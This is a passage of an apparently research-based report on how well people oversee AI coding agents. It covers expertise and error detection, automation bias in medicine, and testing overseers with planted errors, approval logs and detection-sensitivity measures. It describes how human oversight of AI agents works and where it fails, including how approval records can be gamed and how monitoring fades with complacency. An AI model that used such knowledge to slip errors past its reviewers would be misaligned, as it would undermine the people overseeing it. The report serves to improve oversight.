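Differences between the two studies may explain their different results. Most of Kaufman and Murali's participants had at least moderate Python proficiency, so the study is better evidence about the difference between competent and very competent programmers than about beginners. The tasks also differed. Their participants had to follow one dense line of logic that someone else had selected, while people in the other experiment had to decide what might be wrong with the code and invent a test for it. Expertise may help more with choosing what to test than with following a tricky line. However, neither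 study tested that explanation, and Kaufman and Murali looked at experience only as an exploratory question, so they could have missed a modest effect.

They also found that plain-language explanations did not improve accuracy. When an explanation left out one of the assertion's conditions, people were more confident than with no explanation, but no more accurate.

### Skilled users complete more of their work

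Much larger samples are available on whether people succeed with an agent. *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (Anthropic, 2026) analyses about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from about 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026. Claude read each transcript and rated the user's expertise at that task on a five-point scale. It considered how precisely the user gave directions, what they asked Claude to verify, and whether the user tended to correct Claude or the other way round.

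These ratings have little to do with job titles. A senior engineer asking their first question about the programming language Rust counts as a beginner. An accountant who has never used Python can count as an expert if they know exactly which rules a reconciliation script must enforce and spot the case it gets wrong at month-end.

Novices reached what Anthropic calls verified success in 15% of sessions, compared with 28% to 33% for groups rated intermediate or higher. A session counted if a model classified the person's goal as met and the session contained firm evidence, such as passing tests or saved work. In sessions that ran into trouble, experts reached verified success 15% of the time and novices 4%. Novices gave up on 19% of these sessions without producing any code, compared with 5% to 7% for the other groups. All these figures compare sessions of the same kind, value, subject and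 month, by people in the same broad type of occupation.

Experts also got more done per instruction. Claude took about 12 actions in response to a typical expert prompt, compared with about five for a typical novice prompt. Most of that gap seems to reflect differences in the work people were doing and the model they used. Once Anthropic controlled for these and other factors, each step up the scale came with 9% more actions, which implies a gap of roughly 40% between novice and expert.

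#### Why success is not the same as catching errors

A session can succeed without the user noticing any mistakes, because the agent made none, the user described the job well, or a test caught the problem. It can also succeed with a silent defect, because the defect passes the tests. Most of the 43 defects that Dissanayake and colleagues' participants missed would probably not have stopped a session from counting as a verified success, since the code passed its checks and its owner was happy. Conversely, if a user found a dangerous flaw and abandoned the project, the session might be counted as a failure.

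The expertise rating may also be influenced by the outcome, because Claude rated people from the whole transcript, including how the work turned out. When a user catches a mistake and Claude fixes it, the user looks more expert and the session is more likely to end well. If Claude keeps having to correct the user, the user looks like a novice in a session that is already going badly. Experts may also ask for tests more often, and those tests produce the evidence that verified success requires.

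Comparing similar tasks doesn't solve this problem, because the rating and the result still come from the same conversation. Anthropic could separate the two by rating users on earlier sessions or testing them first. The study is good evidence that people who understand a task get more out of an agent, but only indirect evidence that they supervise it better.

### How experienced developers check

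Another approach is to look at what people do with an agent's work before accepting it. In *Are We All Using Agents the Same Way?*, Cynthia, Das and Roy (2026) examined 9,427 pull requests (proposed changes to a shared program) written by coding agents on GitHub up to August 2025. They classed 1,701 developers as either core members, who had written and reviewed the largest share of their project's pull requests, or peripheral members.

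| What happened to accepted changes | Core developers | Peripheral developers |
|---|---|---|
| Review comments on each change that drew any (median) | 3.6 | 2.0 |
| The developer edited the agent's work | 28.3% | 23.5% |
| All automatic checks passed | 51.2% | 43.1% |
| No automatic checks ran | 11.2% | 19.1% |

Core developers were slightly more careful on every measure, but they still left more than 70% of the agent's accepted changes unedited. Across both groups, only about 22% of accepted changes received any review comments.

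These figures describe how developers checked agents' work, not how many errors they caught. An edit may fix a serious bug or only tidy the layout. When Cynthia and colleagues sampled the edits, core developers were mostly reorganising code and improving documentation. Core developers also gave agents more testing and documentation work, which may need a different kind of checking. Core status measures a developer's place in a project, so a highly skilled programmer who has just joined counts as peripheral.

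Survey evidence suggests that continued practice at programming without AI matters more than seniority for how often people check AI-generated code. In *From Prompting to Verification* (2026), about 45% of professionals said they always checked such code before using it, the highest share of any experience group. But experience group no longer predicted checking once the analysis included how long and how often people had used AI and how much they programmed without it. People who programmed more without AI reported checking more often.

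#### Four shortcuts

Experienced people also skip checks on purpose. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 developers who used agents regularly, 13 of whom had programmed for at least seven years. The developers put effort into setting limits and agreeing a plan beforehand, and they rarely watched the agent while it worked. When they reviewed the result, they relied on four shortcuts:

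- They treated the agent's plan as a faithful account of what it had done, and reviewed the plan instead of the code.
- They took passing tests as proof that the code was correct.
- They skimmed summaries, file lists and explanations for anything that looked odd.
- They trusted the agent when it used tools or languages they didn't know.

Dhanorkar and colleagues see these as necessary adaptations to how much material agents produce. One developer read and approved every line in serious projects, and others reviewed less strictly only for prototypes. Much of this adaptation is a sensible use of time, but even a highly skilled developer who relies on passing tests will miss defects that the tests don't catch.

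The interviews can't show how often that happens, or whether novices do worse, and 12 of the 17 interviewees worked at one large company. But they do show that developers who are able to find an error don't always look for one. This may be one reason the differences between core and peripheral developers are so small.

### Doctors given wrong advice

Medical researchers have run better-controlled experiments on whether expertise protects people from automation bias. They can deliberately give doctors wrong advice and compare how doctors with different amounts of experience respond.

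*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes one such study by Dratsch and colleagues. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

In *Diagnostic accuracy of otitis media with and without a fictitious AI support*, Hedman, Kosuta and colleagues (2025) tested 259 Swedish doctors and medical students on 21 photographs of eardrums. The participants first diagnosed the photographs alone, then again with advice from an invented AI system that was wrong about three of the photographs.

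The table's comparison column shows the radiologists' accuracy when the suggestion was right. For the eardrum study, it shows accuracy on the same three photographs before anyone saw the advice.

| Study | Group | Comparison | With wrong advice | Drop (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mammograms | Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% | 59.9 |
| Mammograms | Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% | 56.5 |
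| Mammograms | Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% | 36.8 |
| Eardrums | Students | 35% | 17% | 18 |
| Eardrums | Up to 5 years | 40% | 24% | 16 |
| Eardrums | 6 to 10 years | 42% | 27% | 15 |
| Eardrums | 11 years or more | 56% | 36% | 20 |

The radiologists did about equally well when the suggestions were right, so experience helped only when the suggestions were wrong. In the eardrum study, the most experienced doctors lost as many points as the students did, but still finished ahead because they had started ahead. Experts given wrong advice did worse than novices in the comparison column of the mammogram study, and about as well as students working alone in the eardrum study.

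Both systems were fictitious, and three photographs is a very small sample. But in both studies, people with more expertise caught more errors and still missed some.

#### Training in AI

Training in the weaknesses of AI might help if expertise in medicine is not enough. A randomised trial, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, recruited 44 doctors in Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour course that included critical evaluation of AI output. Each doctor had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT. For half the doctors, the researchers had planted errors in three of the six recommendations.

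Doctors who received the faulty recommendations scored 14.0 percentage points lower on diagnostic reasoning, after adjustment, and chose the right main diagnosis 18.3 points less often. If those averages cover all six cases, and the sound recommendations helped both groups equally, the loss on the cases with faulty recommendations was about twice as large. Using ChatGPT was optional, but NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that about 70% of the doctors in both groups used it.

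The trial shows that a 20-hour course does not remove automation bias. The trial had no untrained doctors for comparison, so it can't show whether the course reduced the bias.

Results in the wider literature are more mixed. Jackson, Brown and colleagues (2026), in *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine*, reviewed 45 studies, only two of which took place in real clinical settings. Ten looked at whether expertise changed how people acted on AI advice. In five, experts followed it less often than others did, and the other five found no clear relationship. Following advice less often helps only when the advice is bad, but two studies did find that experts were less likely to follow incorrect advice in particular. The review also found one study in which knowledge of AI made no difference to performance and one in which it made performance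 worse.

Expertise may protect an agent's overseer less than it protects a doctor who receives a suggestion. The doctor examines the patient's case directly and can form a view of it, as everyone in the eardrum study had done before seeing the advice. An agent's overseer often first sees the problem through the agent's finished work. The errors in these experiments were also common, affecting up to half the cases for some participants. An overseer who meets one error in 20 or one in 100 has less reason to stay alert.

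### How large the effect is and how far it carries

In the three studies that found a clear advantage, the most skilled group judged faulty output correctly two to three and a half times as often as the least skilled. The gap was 40 percentage points for Python programmers, 26 for radiologists and 19 in the eardrum study. The 40-point gap comes from the smallest groups, so 20 to 25 points is probably a safer estimate of the difference between a novice and an expert. Kaufman and Murali's result suggests that the difference may be much smaller among people who are already competent. No group in any of these studies caught more than 57% of the errors.

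In Anthropic's data, most of the gain in success with an agent comes between novice and intermediate users, but intermediates may not supervise as well as experts, because error-catching improves with skill in a different pattern. Among the radiologists, nearly all of the improvement came at the top, where accuracy with wrong suggestions rose from 25% to 46%. Dissanayake and colleagues' advanced programmers were also well ahead of the intermediates, though the groups are too small to say by how much. This is possibly because a working knowledge of a subject is enough to ask for the right thing and recognise an obvious failure, while a plausible error takes deeper knowledge to spot. Kaufman and Murali's finding counts against this explanation, so the question remains open for code.

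None of these studies tested how well the same people detected errors in two fields, so the evidence on whether oversight skill transfers is indirect. Most of it suggests that the skill is fairly specific to the work being overseen. In sessions that produced code, people in software occupations reached verified success 34% of the time and people in other occupations 29%, a small gap compared with the one between novices at the task and everyone else. *Why Johnny Can't Vibe* (Latif, Raihan and colleagues, 2026), a study of Bangladeshi developers, found that how well developers understood code depended on whether they had written it or whether it followed their team's conventions, not on their seniority.

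Even within one programming language, whether someone caught one defect was a poor predictor of whether they caught another. Dissanayake and colleagues gave each participant two silent defects; six people fixed both, 16 fixed one and 14 fixed neither. If everyone had had the same 39% chance of fixing each defect, the expected numbers would be about six, 17 and 13. Moderate differences in skill would fit the results equally well, but large and consistent differences would have produced more people who fixed both or neither.

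Developers may take the fourth shortcut when they lack expertise. One experienced developer whom Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed had shipped a feature written in Go, a language the developer had not known a month earlier. The developer admitted to not being qualified to judge Go code, but had still checked the agent's work: "I reviewed every line and they looked legit."

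## Can an overseer's skill be measured well enough to set limits?

The developer who approved unfamiliar Go code knew they weren't qualified to judge it. A company can't count on every overseer to recognize or admit when they aren't qualified, so it needs another way to find out who can catch an agent's mistakes on which work. The measurement doesn't have to be very precise. In the earlier worked example, a task with a potential loss of $1,000 is worth delegating if its reviewer catches at least 40% of errors, so the company only needs to know whether each person meets that threshold on that task.

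### Seven candidates

| Measure | What it captures | How it can mislead | How someone could game it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-rating | What people believe about their skill | They may be wrong in either direction | Claim more skill than they have |
| Job title | Past hiring and promotion decisions | A title covers work its holder can't judge | Negotiate a better title |
| Time using the tool | Familiarity with the agent | People can repeat a bad habit for years | Leave the agent running |
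| Approval logs | Attention and willingness to refuse | A log doesn't show which decisions were right | Wait before approving, or make trivial edits |
| Written test | Knowledge of the subject and its common faults | Knowing about a fault is different from noticing it | Memorise the answers or ask a chatbot |
| Supervised practice | How a person goes about checking | People take more care when someone is watching | Perform checks they would normally skip |
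| Seeded errors | The share of known mistakes a person catches | Planted mistakes may differ from real ones | Learn what the plants look like, or flag everything |

Job title and time using the tool are easy to collect but are poor guides to someone's skill at a particular task. For instance, a senior engineer can count as a beginner in Rust under Anthropic's expertise ratings, and frequent delegators in Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment caught no more defects than other people. A company that uses time as a measure should take it from the product's records. *The efficiency-gain illusion* (2026) reports that people used AI on simple tasks significantly more often than people predicted they would.

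Tests and supervised practice measure skill more directly, but the results depend on how strict the assessors are. The US Transportation Security Administration (TSA) tests its airport screeners every year on X-ray images and on practical tasks such as bag searches. According to GAO's *Aviation Security* (2016), a report by the US Congress's audit office, first-attempt pass rates dipped in 2010, when TSA staff took over assessment from a contractor and scored less flexibly. They rose in 2015, after the agency split the exam into quarterly parts and allowed practice runs on the practical tasks. In both cases, the pass rates could have changed without any change in the screeners' skill.

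A good test can rank people fairly consistently. In *XRIndex*, 93 people took an X-ray screening test twice, and their scores correlated at 0.72, where 1 would be perfect agreement. Accuracy rose from 77% to 81% between the two halves of a session, so a better score on a retest may partly reflect practice with the test.

### Self-ratings and AI literacy

*AI Makes You Smarter, But None The Wiser* (Fernandes, Villa and colleagues, 2024) reports a study in which 246 people answered 20 logic questions from the US law school admission test, consulting ChatGPT on each one. They scored about three points higher than a comparison group that had worked without AI, but overestimated their own scores by about four points. Participants with more technical knowledge of AI were more confident and judged their scores less accurately. A second study of 452 people, which paid them for accurate self-assessment,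 showed the same pattern.

However, the literacy questionnaire asked people to rate their own understanding of AI, so high scorers may just be people who rate themselves highly at everything. In addition, the participants answered questions with AI's help, which is a different task from reviewing an agent's work.

People sometimes underestimate themselves. In *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026), 704 people predicted their scores on a six-question final test, and every group underestimated on average. People who had worked without AI underestimated by 0.93 points, and those who had used it with no extra support by 0.53. Feedback meant to improve how people monitored their own thinking made no significant difference.

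Confidence in individual answers was more informative. Participants were more confident in a right answer than a wrong one roughly 70% to 75% of the time, both with and without AI, compared with 50% by chance. A company could therefore ask overseers to mark the changes they are unsure of and send those to a second reviewer, even if it ignored their opinion of their overall skill. This would not catch every defect, because people were often confident in their answers when they missed silent defects.

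Training may improve what people do without making their self-ratings any more useful. *Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (2026) found that a workshop on AI literacy improved how students managed their use of a chatbot in a science task but barely changed how they rated themselves. Their self-ratings predicted neither how they managed the chatbot nor how well they did.

### What approval logs can show

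In *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services*, Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues (2026) propose using approval logs more fully. Hsu is a former acting US Comptroller of the Currency, the official who supervises national banks. Under the proposal, each deployed agent would have a profile that states how much it may do, in what setting and under which controls.

In one of the proposed tiers, a person approves every material action. A bank could not claim this tier just by switching approvals on. If the log showed that people accepted everything by reflex, the agent would count as belonging to the next tier up, where it handles a whole task and asks for help only when it is uncertain or meets a defined hazard. Hsu and colleagues would look at several kinds of evidence:

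- Approval times, edit rates and rejection rates show whether reviewers spend time on requests and sometimes disagree with them.
- Records of the display show whether reviewers could see what an action would affect and with what consequences.
- Samples of past reviews show how good the decisions were.
- Habituation tests insert proposals that are wrong in some material way and record whether reviewers notice. The system blocks these proposals before they can do anything, even if a reviewer approves them.

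Approval times and edit rates are easy to fake. A reviewer can leave a request open without reading it, then fix a comma and approve it. Even when these records are accurate, they mostly measure attention. Someone may spend four minutes on every change to a refund script, reject a few good ones and still miss the line that pays customers twice. Sampled reviews and habituation tests come closer to measuring skill because they compare a person's decisions with the right answer.

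The proposal rates the deployment as a whole rather than each reviewer. This needs less testing per person, since ten reviewers who each face ten planted errors provide 100 results. But the average can hide a weak reviewer. If nine reviewers catch 85% of errors and the tenth catches 20%, the group still catches 78.5%. That figure may be enough for a bank that wants to know whether its approval process works, but it doesn't show which reviewers should work alone.

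Nobody has settled what approval time or rejection rate indicates a careful review. Hsu and colleagues say the thresholds need testing in the field, and they leave open whether habituation tests predict how people respond to unusual cases in real work.

### Catching errors without flagging everything

A useful measure of an overseer's skill must include the false-alarm rate, the share of correct outputs that the overseer wrongly flags, as well as the share of errors caught. An overseer who rejects every change will catch every error but also block all the correct work.

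Signal detection theory combines the two rates. It assumes that each piece of work gives the overseer some impression of how suspicious it is. Faulty work seems more suspicious on average, but some of it looks fine and some good work looks odd. The overseer flags anything above a personal threshold. If they lower the threshold, they catch more errors and raise more false alarms. Sensitivity, written *d*′, measures how well they tell faulty work from good work:

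*d*′ = *z*(detection rate) − *z*(false-alarm rate)

Here *z* converts a rate to a standard normal score, so 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1 and 10% becomes about −1.28. A *d*′ of zero means the overseer flags good and faulty work equally often.

In *EduPanel*, Dong, Lin and Lee (2026) asked 12 experts with teaching experience to score 12 teaching videos on ten criteria, each from 1 to 5. The experts scored the videos alone, then saw an AI system's scores and reasons and rated how much they agreed with them. The researchers had changed some of the AI's scores by at least two points, which gave them 26 usable planted errors. They warned the experts that the AI could be wrong but did not mention the planted errors.

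The experts caught 44% of the planted errors and wrongly disagreed with 10% of the sound scores. Their *d*′ was −0.15 − (−1.28), or about 1.13. If they had caught the same 44% but disagreed with 40% of the sound scores, their *d*′ would have been −0.15 − (−0.25), or about 0.10, barely better than flagging at random.

The programmers in Kaufman and Murali's study rejected 49% of wrong assertions and 26% of correct ones, which gives a *d*′ (a measure of how well they told the two apart) of about 0.62. They caught a slightly larger share of errors than the video experts did but were considerably worse at distinguishing errors from correct items, though the two tasks were very different.

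False alarms can also change whether delegation pays. In the worked example, delegating under the advanced overseer gains about $9 a run when the potential loss is $1,000 and there are no false alarms. If the company throws away every change the overseer flags, each false alarm costs it a $40 task. A 10% false-alarm rate would then cost $3.80 a run, so delegation would still pay. A 40% rate would cost about $15 a run, which is more than the $9 gain.

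*d*′ may change when someone's strictness changes but their ability doesn't. In *Detection measures for visual inspection of X-ray images of passenger baggage*, Sterchi, Hättenschwiler and Schwaninger (2019) asked 31 airport screeners to inspect bags normally and then to flag more freely, and the screeners' *d*′ fell when they flagged more. The formula assumes that impressions of faulty and good items vary by the same amount, but impressions of threats probably vary more, since some threats are obvious and others are well hidden. Impressions of an agent's errors may well vary more than impressions of its correct work, too.

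Sterchi and colleagues recommend reporting a second measure that allows for this. With the adjustment they suggest, an overseer who went from catching 44% of errors with 10% false alarms to catching 64% with 40% would be no better or worse at telling errors from correct work, even though their *d*′ would fall from 1.13 to 0.62. When setting limits, it is safer to check both rates first and then use *d*′ to decide how to respond to a poor result. An overseer who catches too few errors may just need to be stricter if their *d*′ is high, but needs training or different work if it is low.

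#### Noticing an error and acting on it

The video experts rarely changed their own scores after seeing the AI's, doing so in 21% of cases with a planted error and 17% of cases with a sound score. Dong and colleagues conclude that experts often recognised a bad score without revising their own. That may have been right, because the experts could revise only their own scores, which they had given without the AI's help.

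An agent's overseer usually has to act on the problems they notice. If they notice something odd about a payment but approve it anyway, the money still goes out. A test of oversight skill should therefore count an error as caught only if the overseer stops or fixes it.

### How many errors a test needs

An overseer who catches 16 of 20 planted errors has an observed detection rate of 80%, but the 95% interval runs from about 58% to 92% by Wilson's method, which suits small samples. If they catch 80 of 100, the interval narrows to between 71% and 87%. Each of the video experts faced 26 planted errors, so one who caught 11 could have had a true rate from about 26% to 61%.

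Waiting for natural errors takes much longer. If an agent errs once in 50 tasks, an overseer who reviews 20 tasks a day would need about 1,000 tasks, or ten working weeks, to encounter 20 errors. If the agent improves until it errs once in 500 tasks, the overseer would need about 10,000. A more reliable reviewer or an independent set of tests would also have to check every task to find the errors the overseer missed, and the company may then not need the first overseer.

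Seeded errors avoid most of this delay because the tester already knows the answers and controls how often errors appear.

### Seeded threats in airport baggage

Airports run tests like this on a large scale. Their X-ray machines project recorded images of bombs, guns and knives onto 1% to 4% of passengers' bags. A screener who suspects a threat presses a button and learns immediately whether it was a test. In the EU, a screener whose score falls below a minimum must take extra training.

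Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues analysed about 1.2 million of these tests in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, covering 728 screeners at a European airport over four years. About 100 tests per screener gave a reliability of 0.7, as long as the images were hard enough, meaning that 70% of the variation in scores came from real differences between screeners and the rest from chance. The researchers advise a reliability of at least 0.8, and ideally more than 0.9, when a score has consequences for the individual.

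Their data fit a standard formula for how reliability grows with the length of a test. If a test has reliability *r*, one that is *k* times as long has reliability *kr*/(1 + (*k* − 1)*r*). Raising reliability from 0.7 to 0.8 therefore requires a test of about 170 items, and reaching 0.9 requires nearly 390. Airports can manage this because screeners see so many bags. Someone who reviews 20 of an agent's changes a day, 3% of which contain a planted error, would need more than a year to see 170 of these errors, and the vendor would probably have replaced the model by then.

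A company might need fewer tests than an airport to tell its overseers apart by skill. Airport screeners have all passed the same certification, so they probably differ less in skill than the people who oversee agents, and larger differences take fewer tests to detect. But different agent errors can require different kinds of knowledge to catch, and in Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment, catching one defect was a poor predictor of catching another.

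Screeners' scores on projected threats also predicted how well they did in nearly 1,200 covert tests, in which the airport sent people through security with real prohibited items. This is encouraging, though Buser and colleagues cite an earlier study that found a modest correlation in one set of data and none in another.

Covert tests can overstate skill when insiders run them. TSA had its local staff organise covert tests at US airports until 2015, when it hired a contractor to run the same tests at 40 airports. Screeners generally did worse on the contractor's tests, and TSA concluded that the earlier pass rates were probably too high. Local officials told GAO that they had trouble finding testers whom the screeners wouldn't recognise. The gap narrowed after TSA shared the contractor's findings with the airports. A software team that wants wide permissions for its members has a reason to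 go easy on them, so somebody outside the team should plant the errors.

### A test for one task

Suppose a company wants to know whether a developer can be the only person who approves an agent's changes to the refund script. The potential loss is $1,000, so the developer needs to catch at least 40% of errors. A usable test could work like this:

1. A specialist collects 20 mistakes that the agent has actually made on similar changes, including some that pass the automatic checks. One might refund the delivery charge twice when a customer returns an order in two parcels. A second specialist confirms that each is really wrong.
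2. The company mixes these with 30 correct changes and shows all 50 to the developer over several days, in the usual review screen. The developer knows that this is a test but not how many errors there are. None of the planted changes can reach the live system.
3. The developer passes if they stop or fix at least ten of the 20 errors and wrongly flag no more than six of the 30 correct changes.
4. If they pass, they may approve changes to the refund script alone. The permission doesn't extend to other work.
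5. The company then plants an error in about 3% of the developer's real reviews, and blocks it if the developer misses it.

An overseer with a true detection rate of one in six, like the beginner's, would almost never pass. One with a true rate of 30% would pass about one time in 20. Someone as good as the advanced overseer, with a 10% false-alarm rate, would still fail about one time in five, so the company should allow retries. But it should limit the number of attempts and use new errors each time, because someone with a 30% detection rate would have more than a one-in-five chance of passing at least once in five attempts.

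At $10 each, the 50 reviews cost $500 of the developer's time, the figure used earlier for an assessment. Preparing the errors costs extra. The result is still rough, because catching ten of the 20 errors is consistent with a true catch rate anywhere from 30% to 70%. The test can screen out people who clearly can't supervise the refund script, but it is too imprecise to rank those who can.

The test in step 2 is probably also too easy, because two in five of the changes are wrong. People are less likely to notice things that rarely occur, which is one reason airports project images of threats onto X-rays of ordinary bags. The errors in step 5 are closer to normal conditions and also give the developer regular practice. If the developer's detection rate on them is much lower than on the test, the company should believe the lower figure.

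#### After a model update

A new model may make fewer mistakes, but they could be harder to spot. Hsu and colleagues propose cancelling an agent's profile when a model change could affect its tested behaviour. In their coding-agent example, the profile expires after a month even without such a change. A company could treat an overseer's test result the same way and require a second approval for refund changes until it has retested the overseer.

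The company first needs some of the new model's mistakes. Waiting for them would take weeks, but it can run the model on old requests for which it already has good tests and collect the failures. It doesn't have to retest every overseer at once. If five overseers each review 20 of the new errors, the 100 results can show whether the group's detection rate has fallen a lot. One person's results show much less, since a drop from 16 catches out of 20 to 12 could easily be chance. If the group's rate hasn't fallen much, the company can retest only the overseers who were close to the pass mark.

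Frequent updates make this expensive. Retesting the developer in full every quarter would cost the company $2,000 a year. At a gain of about $8.60 a run, the developer would need to handle 234 refund changes a year to cover that cost.

### Are planted errors like real ones?

The detection rate depends heavily on which errors the tester plants. The video experts caught 29% of the errors that were two points off and 55% of those that were four points off. A tester could therefore unintentionally raise or lower everyone's score by planting larger or smaller errors.

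Artificial errors can also look fake. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022), 51 screeners rated 600 projected threats and judged that 34% had visible faults or showed an implausible scene, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse, where no attacker would hide it. A screener who learns to look for these signs can score well without getting better at finding guns.

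Using the agent's own past mistakes removes most of the test's artificiality, but the company can only plant errors that somebody eventually found, so the hardest to spot never get into the test. The measured catch rate is therefore better understood as an upper limit. Adding mistakes found through customer complaints or audits should bring it closer to the true rate.

In some kinds of work, people may disagree about what counts as an error. Dong and colleagues had to discard eight of the 34 scores they altered, because the experts disagreed about the right score or because checking it required knowledge from outside the video. A test for overseeing marketing copy would probably have to discard even more items. For work like that, the company could score only clear mistakes, such as a wrong price, and not matters of taste.

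### Surveillance and bias

Timing every approval and planting traps in someone's work are forms of surveillance, and an employer could use the results to discipline people or cut their pay. Some airports already reward or penalise screeners for their scores on projected threats. Hsu and colleagues say their proposed measures need labour protections and safeguards against punitive misuse.

A company can reduce the harm by telling staff that it plants errors, showing them each result straight away and using the scores only to set the agent's permissions. The programme can work without secrecy, since the screeners whom Buser and colleagues studied knew about the monitoring. This doesn't fully answer the objection, because someone who loses a permission could still miss out on interesting work or a promotion. Where the company only needs to know whether its reviews work overall, it should collect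 group scores instead of individual ones.

Tests can also be unfair to some people. Errors written by one team will suit reviewers who learned the job the same way, and a time limit may penalise someone who uses a screen reader. Less obviously, part-time staff are more likely to fail through bad luck because they see fewer errors. Suppose the company withdraws permission from anyone who catches fewer than 40% of the errors planted in a quarter. An overseer who catches 57% on average would lose permission by chance about 4% of the time if they saw 20 errors, but 8% of the time if they worked half the hours and saw ten. The company can fix this by judging everyone after the same number of errors rather than on the same date.

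Job titles and managers' impressions can be biased as well, and that bias is harder to show. With planted errors, the company has a record of who missed what. It can drop an error that one group of capable reviewers misses far more often than another. A developer who fails can ask to see the changes they missed and argue that one was correct.

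## Does experience improve supervision or weaken it?

How well someone oversees an agent can change with experience, so their test result can go out of date even if the agent stays the same. After a few hundred tasks, a developer knows which requests the agent tends to get wrong and may spot trouble sooner. But they may also check less carefully, or get out of practice at work the agent now does. An employer that widens permissions as overseers gain experience is assuming that what they learn outweighs these losses.

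### How trust forms and adjusts

*Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004) reviews research on pilots, plant operators and other people who work with automatic systems. It defines trust as "the attitude that an agent will help achieve an individual's goals" when the outcome is uncertain and the person has something to lose. It distinguishes this attitude from reliance, which is a behaviour. A developer might distrust an agent and use it anyway because a deadline is close, or trust it and still write the code by hand because explaining the job would take longer.

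People decide how far to trust a system based on its performance (what it has done so far), its process (how it works), and its purpose (what its designers built it for). A new user of a coding agent has no record to judge it by and may trust it because the vendor says it is for coding. Later, the user can judge it by its results. Lee and See found that trust is fragile when it rests on only one of the three bases.

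Trust can also be specific to one part of a system. In simulated industrial plants, a fault in one automatic controller did not make operators distrust similar controllers that worked independently. This suggests that people can judge separately what a system does well and badly, which is encouraging for setting autonomy by task. Doing so may be harder with an agent that handles database changes and page layouts through the same chat window.

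When operators notice a fault, their trust falls and then recovers gradually. Lee and See describe an equation in which the effect of a fault is largest at first and fades exponentially. The equation explained 60% to 86% of the variation in how much operators relied on the automation. A small fault with unpredictable results reduced trust more than a large, constant one, and operators remained suspicious of a system that was unreliable at first, even after it improved.

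People will keep relying on a system with a fault they know about if they can work around it. This is the best argument that experience improves supervision. A developer who has learned that an agent mishandles time zones can check the dates and leave the rest unchecked. Training can have a similar effect. Air traffic controllers trusted a decision aid more appropriately after they learned in which situations it was reliable.

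But people can only learn from faults they notice. Lee and See point out that operators may monitor a system less often when they trust it highly, so their trust can keep growing even though the system occasionally fails.

### Why reliable systems breed complacency

According to Bainbridge (1983), automation leaves a plant operator to monitor the system and, when it goes wrong, to take over or call someone more experienced. Both tasks are hard to do well after a long period without faults. Bainbridge cites vigilance research which found that even highly motivated people cannot watch effectively for rare events for more than about half an hour.

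*Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review by Parasuraman and Manzey, finds that complacency arises when other tasks compete with the automated one for a person's attention. It affects experts as well as novices, and simple practice does not overcome it.

The experiments that Lee and See describe fit this account. People whose only job was to monitor an automatic system detected almost all its failures. When they also had other tasks and the system was highly reliable, they missed many more. Researchers found the same pattern with highly experienced pilots, and then with rarer faults. Developers who start an agent and turn to their email are in the same situation as the people who had other tasks.

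The cruise ship *Royal Majesty* drifted off course for 24 hours after its navigation system malfunctioned, and then ran aground. The crew did not intervene, although they presumably knew how to navigate.

Overseers are sometimes right to check less. Lee and See mention the argument that an operator who monitors a reliable system less often may be striking the right balance between the effort of monitoring and the chance of a failure. In the earlier worked example, if the agent's error rate really fell from 5% to 1%, the advanced overseer would be right to stop reviewing tasks with a potential loss of $1,000. Complacency is a mistake only if the overseer overestimates the agent's reliability.

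Employers also can't easily tell from people's attitudes who will be complacent. In one experiment, people who scored high on a questionnaire about complacency towards automation detected 53.4% of failures, while low scorers detected 18.7%. An employer that let the people who sounded most suspicious of AI oversee more autonomous agents might be picking the wrong people.

### How a clean record can mislead

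An agent can look more reliable to a less skilled overseer. Suppose an agent fails in 5% of tasks, and the failures its overseer misses are never discovered. If the overseer notices a share *d* of failures, the chance that they notice no failures in 100 tasks is (1 − 0.05*d*)^100. The table uses the detection rates from the earlier worked example.

| Overseer | Share of failures noticed | Chance of noticing none in 100 tasks | Failure rate that a clean record rules out |
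|---|---|---|---|
| Beginner | 1/6 | 43% | Above 17.7% |
| Advanced | 4/7 | 6% | Above 5.2% |
| Perfect | All | 0.6% | Above 3.0% |

The agent fails about five times for each overseer, but the beginner has a 43% chance of noticing none of the failures, nearly eight times the advanced overseer's chance. The beginner can therefore gain confidence in the agent from the same flawed work that would have made the advanced overseer cautious.

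The last column shows the failure rates that overseers who knew their own detection rate could rule out, with 95% confidence, after seeing no failures. The beginner could rule out only failure rates above about 18%, which doesn't justify less supervision. In practice, few people know their detection rate, and a beginner who assumes they would have noticed any failure will conclude that the failure rate is below 3%. A company that has tested its overseers with seeded errors can correct their estimates.

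Even when beginners notice a failure, the extra caution it produces may fade before they notice another. They notice an average of one failure per 120 tasks, compared with one per 35 for the advanced overseer. Suppose the extra caution fades exponentially, as in the equation Lee and See describe, and 37% of it is left after 20 tasks. The 20 is invented, since nobody has measured this for coding agents. The advanced overseer would still have 17% of the extra caution after 35 tasks, while the beginner would have almost none after 120.

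Complacency can cancel out skill in this example. An advanced overseer who gets used to the agent and reviews only a quarter of its tasks notices one in seven of its failures. They then have a 49% chance of noticing no failures over the next 100 tasks, slightly higher than a beginner who reviews every task.

The assumption that missed failures never surface is pessimistic, because customers complain and programs crash. If half of the missed failures surfaced during the same 100 tasks, the beginner's chance of a spotless record would drop from 43% to about 5%. An employer can help by tracing each bug to the review where it was missed and telling the reviewer. In Dissanayake and colleagues' study, participants caught more defects after they saw how their earlier solutions had done.

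### How Claude Code users change with experience

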